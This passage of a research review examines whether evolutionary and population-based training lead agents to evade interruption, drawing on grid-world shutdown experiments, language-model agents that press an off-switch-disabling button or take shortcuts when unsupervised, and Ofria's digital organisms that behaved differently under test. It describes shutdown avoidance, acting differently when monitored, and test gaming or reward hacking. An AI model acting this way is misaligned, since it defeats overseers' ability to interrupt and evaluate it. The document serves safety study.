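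As with the robot that drives through water, if the designer recorded the action the agent chose after drinking the whisky, a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. But the designer must know in advance which changes of action are legitimate interventions and which are damage. An evolution strategy keeps no record of individual actions, so unless someone changes the scores, selection for higher scores leads it both to avoid the whisky and to go to the button.

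### One evolution strategy in very small worlds

Langlois and Everitt's paper appears to be the only published test of an evolutionary method under interruption. It covers a single evolution strategy, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with a genetic algorithm or population-based training. The number of episodes used to score each candidate also matters. Their evolution strategy initially averaged 100 episodes per candidate, which they found more stable than using one. With the original grid's rewards, an agent that takes the direct route outscores one that presses the button only if it freezes in at most two of the 100 episodes, which practically never happens at an interruption rate of 50%. A genetic algorithm that ran each candidate once and kept the top 20% could have learned not to press the button in the same grid.

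The policies were also far simpler than a neural network. Each was a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, so behavior in simulation had no effect on behavior in reality unless the score linked them. Simulation-Oversight has three states with three possible actions in each, so there are only 27 deterministic policies. The agent can also tell simulation from reality perfectly. A network would use the same parameters in both situations, so good behavior in one might carry over to the other, especially if they looked alike. The experiment shows what selection rewards when the agent can easily behave differently in simulation and in reality, but not whether an evolution strategy would find such a policy in a large network.

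The button that disables interruptions is also easy to find. It is a single cell a short walk from the direct route, so an agent that wanders at random will step on it early in training. Disabling a real safeguard might take many steps that bring no reward until the last one succeeds, and a method that sees only total scores would get no signal from partial progress. Its failure to disable such a safeguard would therefore be weak evidence about its incentives. The experiments also kept the interruption rate at 50%, far above the 2.8% at which pressing the button starts to increase average reward.

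### Changing the reward for shutdown

More recent grid experiments test ways to remove the incentive, but with other kinds of learner. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement learning agents in grids where stepping on a button makes the episode longer. They designed a reward that leads the agent to choose at random among the available episode lengths and to perform well for whichever length it gets. The agents came close to the best possible result on both goals. This approach deals with episodes that end early, a form of interruption that Q-learning doesn't ignore by default.

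*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) used a variant of the warehouse grid in which the agent can refuse a shutdown request. The agent earns the most reward by going directly to the target and refusing. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent gains by pressing the button first. If the designer rewards acceptance, it gains by going back to trigger more requests. Hudson reports that standard training methods led agents to resist shutdown even in these simple grids.

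Hudson's remedy pays the agent for each action *a* as soon as it chooses it:

$$R_C = Q(s,a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{accept}]$$

The first term is the predicted return if the agent takes the action and refuses any shutdown request. The second is a small bonus δ for accepting. The discount factor is 0, so the agent ignores later rewards and has no reason to stay active to collect them. The best plan is now to go directly to the target and accept any request. In Hudson's grids, this change led agents to accept shutdown.

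An evolution strategy would undo part of this design if it scored each run by the sum of its rewards. Longer runs collect more rewards, so avoiding shutdown would again raise the score. To prevent this, a designer would have to score each decision as a separate one-step episode, which would lose much of the simplicity of scoring whole runs.

### Language models in the grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, later gave the same grids to language models as text. They first tested four models without training them on the task. The prompt showed the grid, identified the model's symbol and listed the four possible moves. It didn't mention a goal, rewards or an off switch. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, divided among five seeds.

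| Model | Hidden score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |

The hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route scores 42 and the route past the button scores 38. The last model therefore seems to accept interruption almost perfectly. Its observed score is also consistent with always taking the direct route, which would average about −4 with a 50-step limit.

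But when Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning, they found that it had misread the map. It took the letter marking the interruption cell for an item to collect and walked into it. When the cell froze it, the model wrote that the item "must have been picked up". Because it had not recognized the interruption, its score doesn't show how it would act if it did. Low scores can also mislead. In two of the five seeds, GPT-4.1-mini scored −50 in every episode, which means it never reached the goal. Those scores reflect failure at the task, so they don't show the model's attitude to the switch.

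Gallego described to models how each grid works and told them to reach the target efficiently. With that prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route over the button and scored 38 in uninterrupted episodes. Gallego then had the model revise its instructions after every three episodes, without changing its weights. When it received only its rewards, it kept pressing the button. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it switched to the direct route and scored 42. Results for a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, were mixed.

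The warnings taught Claude a rule about one cell, which it wrote down as a "dangerous hazard", but did not make it indifferent to interruption in general. It is unclear whether pressing the button protected the agent in Gallego's version of the grid. In one run without warnings, the agent pressed the button in every uninterrupted episode, yet it was interrupted in all three episodes of one round. Claude's preference for the button may therefore have come from the description of the grid rather than from experience. If so, a language model can plan to disable an off switch before any training method has rewarded it for doing so.

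Neither study shows how training under interruption changes a language model. Gallego did not train any weights. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but only on Absent Supervisor, Boat Race, Island Navigation and Distributional Shift, leaving out the off-switch grid. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares the total scores of several attempts (here, four) at the same task.

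Absent Supervisor comes closest to testing evasion, since the agent can behave differently when unsupervised. By Gallego's figures for this grid, the safe route earns 41, while the shortcut earns 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one. An agent that always took the shortcut would average 32. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40, but only about 25 on its hidden score, which penalizes the shortcut even without a supervisor. The model therefore seems to have usually taken the safe route under supervision and the shortcut otherwise. Çağatan and Zhao instead describe the models as locking into the shortcut before they discover the safe route. They also stopped training the largest model on this task before it had fully converged.

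Scoring whole runs was one possible cause, because it doesn't identify which steps deserved credit. Çağatan and Zhao tested this with GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual actions taken from the same state. The result in Absent Supervisor was the same. They attribute this to the models not trying the safe route during training, which left no good attempts for more precise credit to reinforce.

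## Experiments on what population-based training selects for

Population-based training (PBT) selects among agents that are also learning on their own, so its outer loop could favor evasion even when each agent's own update rule ignores interruptions. Nobody seems to have tested this by interrupting agents. The closest evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, who tested whether an outer loop can bring back an incentive that the inner learner lacks. They applied PBT to short-sighted learners and checked whether the learners began to give up reward now for more reward later.

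### Incentives that a learner doesn't act on

Krueger and colleagues studied learning systems that change the data they will later receive, an effect they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. A news site, for example, might train a recommender to predict what its readers will click. The recommender can score better by predicting more accurately or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

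In their terms, an incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would acquire the behavior more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way.

A recommender has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict than others. If it learns only from its current prediction, it may not learn to act on this incentive, because its updates don't connect today's recommendation with tomorrow's readers. An outer loop that compares whole recommenders over time may reveal the incentive, but a recommender may still not learn to drive readers away, because working out which articles do so may be too hard.

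The off switch in the warehouse grid fits the same scheme. Every learner has an incentive to disable it, but Q-learning does not respond to that incentive if interruptions override the agent's actions.

### Two tests for short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that they could expect even a weak learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round instead of having a variance of σ². A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and subtracts σ² from it in the next. This trade doesn't benefit a learner that minimizes only its current error. A learner fails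 the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5 for the second number.

In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't observe. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, whatever the agent did last time, but it also lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

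The agent learned with REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0, so only the current reward counted. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to defect, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to change its environment to earn more reward later. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

The learners almost never failed without PBT but often failed when PBT was added with a large population, although the rewards and the inner update rule were the same. PBT ran its selection step after every interval of T inner steps and scored each learner only on the last step of that interval.

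Krueger and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. As they had expected, larger populations and shorter intervals both led to more failures. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that does well by cooperating, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

### Longer horizons and correlated actions

One explanation is that the outer loop scores an agent after several steps, when its earlier actions have already affected its reward. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the agent's parameters to maximize total reward over the last T steps. The agents then failed the test only when T was greater than 1. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even without PBT's selection.

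But PBT also produced cooperation at T = 1, when it scored each agent on a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's policy and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is collecting the reward for that earlier cooperation.

They illustrate this with five agents that have no inner learning and all cooperate until agent A1 switches to defecting. They describe the first two steps of the table below and say that the cycle then repeats. The remaining steps follow from applying the same rules.

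| Step | A1 | A2 | A3 to A5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 onto A2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 onto A1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 |
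| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A3 onto A2 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | No effect |

Defecting is advantageous for exactly one step, so it spreads to a second agent and then disappears. In the actual experiments, the inner learner also pushed every agent toward defecting, and the outer loop had to copy cooperators often enough to outweigh this.

The outer REINFORCE learner didn't reveal the incentive at T = 1, probably for the same reason that REINFORCE misestimates the effect of an inspector who examines the whole policy. REINFORCE compares actions taken under one policy, and the current action has no effect on the current situation, whereas PBT compares policies that have each already shaped the situation in which PBT scores them.

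### A Q-learner that also cooperates

Krueger and colleagues then looked for an algorithm that could fail through correlation alone, and chose Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In the five runs shown in the main text, three agents cooperated 80–90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, including those five, 10 agents cooperated most of the time and the others learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

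The agent can't see its previous action, so it keeps only one estimate for each action. If it were equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But it chooses at random only a tenth of the time and otherwise repeats its preferred action. Its experience of cooperating therefore comes mostly from rounds after it cooperated, where cooperating earns 0, and its experience of defecting can come mostly from rounds after it defected, where defecting earns −1/2.

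This doesn't make cooperation stable. When a cooperating agent defects at random, it earns 1/2, and its estimate for defecting rises. Once that estimate exceeds its estimate for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly and earns −1/2 each time after the first, which lowers the estimate until the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed close together at about −0.07.

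A policy gradient method without an outer loop passed the test, while a Q-learner without one sometimes failed. This is evidence against a simple divide between value-based learners and population methods.

However, the failure occurred only when Krueger and colleagues set the previous action to "cooperate" and gave the agent one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The failure also depended on the previous action being hidden. An agent that could see it would keep a separate estimate for each entry in the reward table, and defecting is better in both rows. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorem about Q-learning and interruptions, which assumes that the agent sees its state. It still suggests caution about agents that can't see everything their earlier actions have changed.

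### Recommending news

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step, the program draws a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on an article according to that type's interests. The recommendation then changes the readers in two ways:

- The type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, at a rate of 0.03.
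- The type's interest in that kind of article rises at a rate of 0.003, and the program rescales its interests.

The recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, then repeated the trials with the same random seeds and PBT added. PBT compared the recommenders by accuracy every 10 steps. It copied networks but did not alter any settings, so any effect it had came from copying alone.

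The simulation is built so that recommendations change readers, so the experiment could only test whether PBT made the change faster or larger. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

Faster change could be a side effect of better recommenders, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with PBT changed their readers less than those trained without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

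That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. An audience with uniform tastes is easier to predict, so a recommender can reach 60% partly because its audience has already changed. The results also held only when the initial mix of readers was nearly even and the audience changed faster than its interests. If evasion works similarly, weak agents could pass a safety test that stronger agents trained by the same method would fail.

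### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If N is larger than the PBT interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection. An agent that cooperates still gives up reward, but another agent receives the benefit.

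In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping changes which agents selection favors. Let c be the share of agents that cooperate. With swapping, each agent has a chance of about c of arriving in a copy where the previous agent cooperated. Defectors then average c − 1/2 and cooperators c − 1, so cooperators average half a point less whatever the value of c. Without swapping, an agent that has been cooperating for a while scores half a point more than one that has been defecting.

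Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to its level without PBT in both tests. It also prevented the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was PBT with 10 agents and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far PBT changed the readers. Without PBT, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for this simulation because the copies develop different audiences, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly in the next.

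Swapping agents between episodes would also not discourage evasion in the warehouse grid, because an agent there presses the button and benefits within the same episode. Swapping could help if a disabled switch stayed disabled in later episodes, because other agents would then get most of the benefit.

### PBT around a Q-learner that people interrupt

These results suggest that an outer loop could restore an incentive to avoid interruption. This is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues didn't interrupt any agents, and Langlois and Everitt interrupted theirs but didn't put an outer loop around the learners. The warehouse grid shows how it could happen.

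When interruptions override the agent's moves and the program records the moves it executes, each inner learner comes to prefer the direct route. But the outer loop ranks agents by the returns they actually collect. With interruptions in half of the episodes, agents that press the button average 38, while agents that take the direct route average −29. If any agent is pressing the button when PBT compares them, PBT will copy it.

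Because PBT doesn't add noise to the parameters, the first such agent must come from the inner learning. For example, an agent might temporarily overestimate the value of the button. If one agent in 100 does this at any given time, a population of 10 contains at least one such agent about 10% of the time, a population of 100 about 63% of the time, and a population of 1,000 almost always.

After copying, Q-learning resumes and starts to correct the error. Suppose a copied agent values the button route at 46, which is 8 points too high, and the direct route at 42. If its other estimates are accurate, it will return to the direct route once the error falls below 4 points. This takes 7 episodes with a learning rate of 0.1 and 69 with a learning rate of 0.01.

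Jaderberg and colleagues left at least a million steps between comparisons, or about 83,000 episodes on the button route. At that interval, Q-learning would correct a mistaken estimate long before the next comparison. Copying such estimates could keep the behavior in the population only if PBT compared agents every few episodes, which fits the finding that short intervals led to more failures.

Copied settings could have a more lasting effect, because Q-learning doesn't correct them. An agent with a low learning rate keeps pressing the button for longer, so selection would favor slow learners. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that PBT already tends to lower learning rates too early, because doing so improves performance immediately. This tendency would also slow the correction of button pressing.

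If the inner learner is a method like Rainbow, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards could matter even more. At an interruption rate of 50%, each frozen step in that sum lowers the estimated value of the direct route by half a point on average. A sum with more than eight frozen steps would therefore make the four-point detour to the button worthwhile. If PBT could adjust this setting, agents that used long sums would learn to press the button, score 38 and spread. The inner learner would then avoid interruptions even if selection stopped.

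A designer could prevent this by comparing agents in episodes without interruptions, where the direct route scores higher. Jaderberg and colleagues allow the score used for selection to differ from the inner learner's objective, so PBT wouldn't need to change. But people couldn't use the off switch during these evaluations, which may be acceptable only in a simulator.

### How far ahead the outer loop looks

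PBT has a longer horizon than a learner with a discount factor of 0, but its horizon isn't especially long. Jaderberg and colleagues describe it as "inherently greedy", since it copies whichever agents are doing best at the moment. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) links this greediness to how often PBT runs its selection step.

PBT's greediness should limit what it can select for. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives one step later. If disabling a safeguard took a long time and benefited the agent only after the next comparison, PBT would probably replace the agent before then. Longer intervals between comparisons would help such an agent survive, but they would also give the inner learner more time to unlearn the behavior.

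Some training methods are short-sighted on purpose, so it also matters for them whether an outer loop can restore long-term incentives. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents on their immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful each action would be later. In one grid environment, an agent could block a camera and then score twice for a task it should complete once. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this behavior, but their method did not. In another experiment, agents trained with their method still exploited the reward when the overseer's approval depended on what had happened after the action.

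A PBT loop that ranked these agents by their final results would bring the same information back into training. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test such a loop, and their experiments concern reward hacking rather than interruption. Still, their result on approval suggests that designers who rely on short-sighted training should check what every level of the training process selects for.

That could include selection by people. *Non-myopia stories*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that engineers act as an outer loop when they adjust training settings and keep the best models. They choose among fewer models than PBT does, and the post leaves open whether their selection is strong enough to have the same effect.

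The post also describes hypothetical agents that learn to collect as many stamps as possible each day, while an outer loop copies the best collectors every 50 days. According to the post, this selects for agents that maximize stamps over all days. A commenter objects that it selects only for behavior that led to stamps in the past, which need not involve planning. Another replies that agents able to plan would outperform the rest and spread. The answer affects how evasion would generalize, since an agent that has only learned a route over one button may leave an unfamiliar off switch alone. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues can't settle the dispute, because their prisoner's dilemma agents consist of a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

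There seems to be no full published replication of these experiments, and no version with interruptions. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a co-author of the original study proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models, but reports no results. The test evaluates learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to tell a finished model what its goal is. A prompt could state the goal, but the result might depend on its wording. The co-author prefers to fine-tune the model in the test with rewards for the current step only, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. The co-author also warns that a model might recognize the test and behave deceptively, especially since the original paper is probably in its training data.

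## Case reports from digital evolution

Outside controlled experiments, much of the evidence about evolutionary methods consists of researchers' anecdotes about their own projects. Many come from *digital evolution*, in which a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes, and some leave more copies than others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such anecdotes, which cover flaws in a score or simulator as well as valid solutions that nobody expected. In one, from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to get past a rule for deleting them.

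### A rule for deleting fast replicators

Ofria worked with Avida, a system whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves. An experiment typically starts from one hand-written program that can only copy itself. Avida feeds numbers to the organisms, and an organism that performs certain operations on them runs faster and so makes more copies. The programs that leave the most copies take over, without the experimenter choosing parents by a formula.

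Ofria wanted to know how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A line of organisms can do well by copying itself quickly or by being robust, meaning that mutations do it little damage. The published study, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), found that slower but more robust organisms outcompeted faster ones once the mutation rate was high enough. To study robustness by itself, Ofria tried to keep replication from speeding up.

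He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. The system deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

Ofria eventually realized that the test always used the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. In an earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005), the organisms instead "stopped processing numbers" during the test, which would have removed their speed advantage without necessarily halting them. Either response would have passed, because the rule deleted only mutants that replicated faster than their parents.

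Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now sometimes skipped the tasks that sped up their replication, so a mutant could pass its test if it happened to skip them then. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

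This is evidence about intervention itself, specifically removing candidates from a population. The fixed-input stage also resembles the experiment in which Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy behaved well only when simulated, but Ofria's organisms evolved this behavior in a project that wasn't designed to look for it.

### Why passing half of the time is enough

The test ran only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a mutant that had passed were never at risk of failing it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary organism makes one copy per round and an organism that performs the task makes three. A mutant that performs the task half the time makes two copies per round on average, so its line triples each round while an ordinary line doubles.

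Start with ten such mutants and ten ordinary organisms. The test deletes about five of the mutants. After *t* rounds, the two groups number

$$5\times 3^t \quad\text{and}\quad 10\times 2^t$$

The mutants lead 45 to 40 after two rounds and outnumber the ordinary organisms by about 29 to 1 after ten. This happens because the test halves the mutants' number only once, while their faster copying gives them an advantage in every round.

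Testing every copy would not have solved the problem. If an organism performs the task with probability *q*, it makes 1 + 2*q* copies per round, and each copy passes with probability 1 − *q*. Its line then grows each round by a factor of

$$1+(1+2q)(1-q)$$

For q = 1/2 this is 2, the same as for an ordinary line. But for q = 1/4 it is 2.125, so organisms that perform the task a quarter of the time would still spread.

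Repeating the test has a similar weakness. Suppose Ofria had tested each new mutant ten times and deleted it after a single fast result. A mutant that performs the task half of the time would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, but one that performs it 5% of the time would pass 60% of the time. If its exact copies again went untested, its line would overtake an ordinary one after 11 rounds. Stricter testing of this kind slows the increase in replication rates and favors organisms that perform the task less often.

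The final rule tracked lineages and measured whether organisms out-replicated their ancestors in the real environment. Because an organism gains from the task only by doing this, it could no longer stay safe in one environment while benefiting in another.

### No model of the experimenter

The organisms already read the input numbers to perform their tasks, so a mutation only had to make an organism respond differently to the numbers used in the test. The test deleted fast mutants that lacked such a response and kept those that had it, so the response spread. This process does not require an organism to represent Ofria, the test or its own deletion.

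After Ofria randomized the inputs, the organisms behaved in the same unpredictable way in the test and normal environments, so they didn't need to distinguish between them.

Later retellings often suggest more. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, presents the case as a real example of a *treacherous turn*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Bostrom imagines a system intelligent enough to realize that good behavior will get it released. Muehlhauser's broader definition requires only that a system learn to detect monitoring, hide its unwanted properties while monitored, and show them otherwise. The organisms meet this definition as long as the test inputs are fixed, but their random strategy doesn't, because it involves no detection.

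*AI Deception* (2023) classifies the case as "cheating the safety test", alongside the Volkswagen cars that polluted less during emissions tests. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to do this, whereas nobody programmed Ofria's organisms to stop replicating. Ofria's test was also meant to hold one variable constant in an experiment on mutation, not to check safety.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) treat "playing dead" more exactly in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. In their paper, a policy plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment,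 every policy within ε/2 of the best return shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't play dead. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce policies that never shut down.

Ofria's organisms could likewise resume replicating after the test. The theorem applies to nearly optimal policies however they were trained, so it isn't specific to evolutionary methods. It suggests that a shutdown test should check whether the agent can start again.

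### Programs that passed their tests without being repaired

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. A user supplies tests that a correct program should pass, and a candidate's fitness is the number it passes. GenProg changes code at random, unlike newer systems in which a language model writes the mutations. Weimer (2013) described many of its failures in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, and Lehman and colleagues retell three of them.

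The case closest to evading interruption involves a limit on processor time, which was meant to catch candidate programs stuck in an endless loop. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no computation, they never reached the limit. This counts as evading interruption if the limit is considered a way of ending long episodes.

It is less clear that selection favored the sleeping programs for evading the limit. Neither account reports how many of them appeared or what they scored. A program that never finishes should fail any test that requires an answer, but it might pass one that only checks that no error occurred. Weimer advises test writers to check whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass. The sleeping programs may have earned a high score this way, or they may have been random mutants that the limit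 failed to catch.

In another case, the tests compared each candidate program's output with files of correct answers. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks, so the deletion gave the program responsible no advantage over its rivals. A single random change was enough to ruin the measurement for the whole population, without selection favoring tampering over several generations.

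The third case came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Weimer reports a similar result for a web server with a security hole in the function that receives data from users. GenProg removed the function, which none of the five tests covered. With a sixth test, GenProg found a good repair.

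Some of the most alarming behavior in GenProg's programs probably arose from chance mutations rather than selection. Weimer lists programs that killed the process that had launched them and others that used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. This would look like an escape attempt if an agent did it to its supervisor, but a candidate that stops GenProg's search also stops the process that would have copied it.

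The GenProg cases also provide little evidence about how evolution differs from other kinds of search. Weimer's later lecture, *Automated Program Repair*, reports that about 99% of GenProg's candidates had identical test results, so selection had little basis for choosing among them. The lecture also describes a method without genetic programming that tries possible repairs one at a time, skips any equivalent to an earlier one, and stops when a repair passes every test. On 105 defects, this method needed about a tenth as many test runs as GenProg. It would also accept the empty list, because the weakness is in the tests.

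### How few anecdotes involve evasion

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four categories by the kind of surprise. Two of the categories cover faulty fitness functions and software bugs, and together they contain 19 distinct cases if each GenProg result is counted separately. The table regroups these 19 cases by what the evolved candidates did.

| What happened | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
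| Evaded a removal rule or limit | Ofria's organisms; the sleeping programs; a robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper | 3 |
| Corrupted the measurement | The deleted answer files; game moves that crashed opposing programs; seven exploits of faulty simulators or games | 9 |
| Exploited a loose objective | The empty list; tall creatures that fell over instead of walking; creatures that somersaulted instead of jumping; networks that followed the order of food and poison; a lens over 20 meters thick; impossible rock layers | 6 |
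| None of these | A robot arm that swung itself around after a bug disabled its main motor | 1 |

Of the three cases, only Ofria's organisms clearly show a behavior that spread because it prevented removal. In the robot arm experiment, the researchers had disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and the search found movements that struck a box in a way that pushed the fingers apart. This reduced the effect of a restriction that people had imposed, but the task was to move the box to as many places as possible, and nobody intervened while the arm was working. The sleeping programs are doubtful because their scores are unknown.

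The second group is also mixed. In seven of its nine cases, the candidates exploited an existing fault. In a simulated aircraft landing, for example, the braking force became too large for the computer to store, and the program sometimes recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing. In the other two cases, a candidate damaged something outside itself. One deleted the answer files. The other, a neural network in a student tic-tac-toe competition on an unlimited board, won by playing extremely distant moves. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to enlarge their boards to include these moves, and forfeited.

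Crashing an opponent is evidence about reward hacking, not interruption, because the opponents weren't overseeing the network and the rules rewarded winning by forfeit. It does resemble disabling a supervisor in that both remove something that could have lowered the score.

### Selection for staying unchanged

A few of the other anecdotes involve a pressure with no direct counterpart in a single Q-learning agent. In an evolving population, a candidate's success depends on its descendants' traits as well as its own score.

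Early researchers in genetic programming noticed that evolved programs kept growing and were full of code that did nothing. This happened because a random change is less likely to damage a program if most of its code does nothing. Such a program scores no better than a compact one, but more of its offspring work. In another project, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero, which prevented later improvement.

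In a third example, simulated organisms could secrete a substance that helped their neighbors. Researchers increased the fitness penalty for secretion and expected secretion to disappear. It persisted in some populations because its genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to live, so most mutations that removed the secretion genes also damaged the essential ones.

Nobody was trying to stop these organisms, so the cases aren't examples of evading intervention. They do suggest that an unwanted trait can be hard to remove if it shares code or parameters with something useful, because few mutations will eliminate the trait without harming the useful function. An inspector who rejects candidates with the trait may then have to discard many otherwise good ones before finding one without it.

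### What anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists and selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. The contributors became co-authors and gave first-hand accounts, so the stories are more reliable than rumors. They aren't a representative sample, though, because people submitted them when something surprising had happened and the organizers then chose among them. Nobody counted the experiments in which evolution could have exploited a test but didn't. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how common such surprises are.

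There is also a bias in the other direction, so reward hacking may be more common than the literature suggests. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that researchers often treat a bad fitness function as their own mistake, correct it and publish only the final experiment. The relative size of the two biases is unknown, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often reward hacking occurs.

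Ofria's case is also thinly documented. The abstract of the 2001 study doesn't mention it. The accounts from 2005 and 2018 disagree about what the organisms did in the test, and neither gives the evolved code, the number of runs or the number of populations in which the behavior appeared. It is therefore unknown whether the behavior would usually evolve or Ofria saw a rare event.

The collection also contains no comparison with other kinds of learner. Nobody gave a Q-learning agent the same test as Ofria's organisms, and it isn't obvious how one would, since Avida has no agent that updates estimates from rewards. Systems trained without evolution can also fool evaluators. *AI Deception* describes a simulated robot hand that OpenAI researchers trained from human approval to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Lehman lists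 as an open question whether evolutionary methods raise different safety problems from other machine learning.

These objections concern how often evasion happens and which methods cause it. They are weaker against the claim that evasion can happen without intent, because one genuine case would establish that. If Ofria's report is accurate, selection alone produced programs that behaved differently under inspection. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point with an analogy to prey animals, which can evolve camouflage without knowing that they are hiding. The paper extends the analogy to AI systems that behave differently during evaluation, without claiming that they have mental states or a drive to preserve themselves.

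The fact that evasion can evolve is only weak evidence that a particular optimizer will produce it. According to Discover, a single Avida organism could produce tens of thousands of copies within minutes, so even a rare mutation had many chances to appear. A genetic algorithm with 1,000 neural networks gets far fewer attempts per generation. Ofria's first test also used a fixed set of numbers that made it recognizable, and a network would need a similar signal to behave well only during an inspection.

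## Evolution strategies applied to language models

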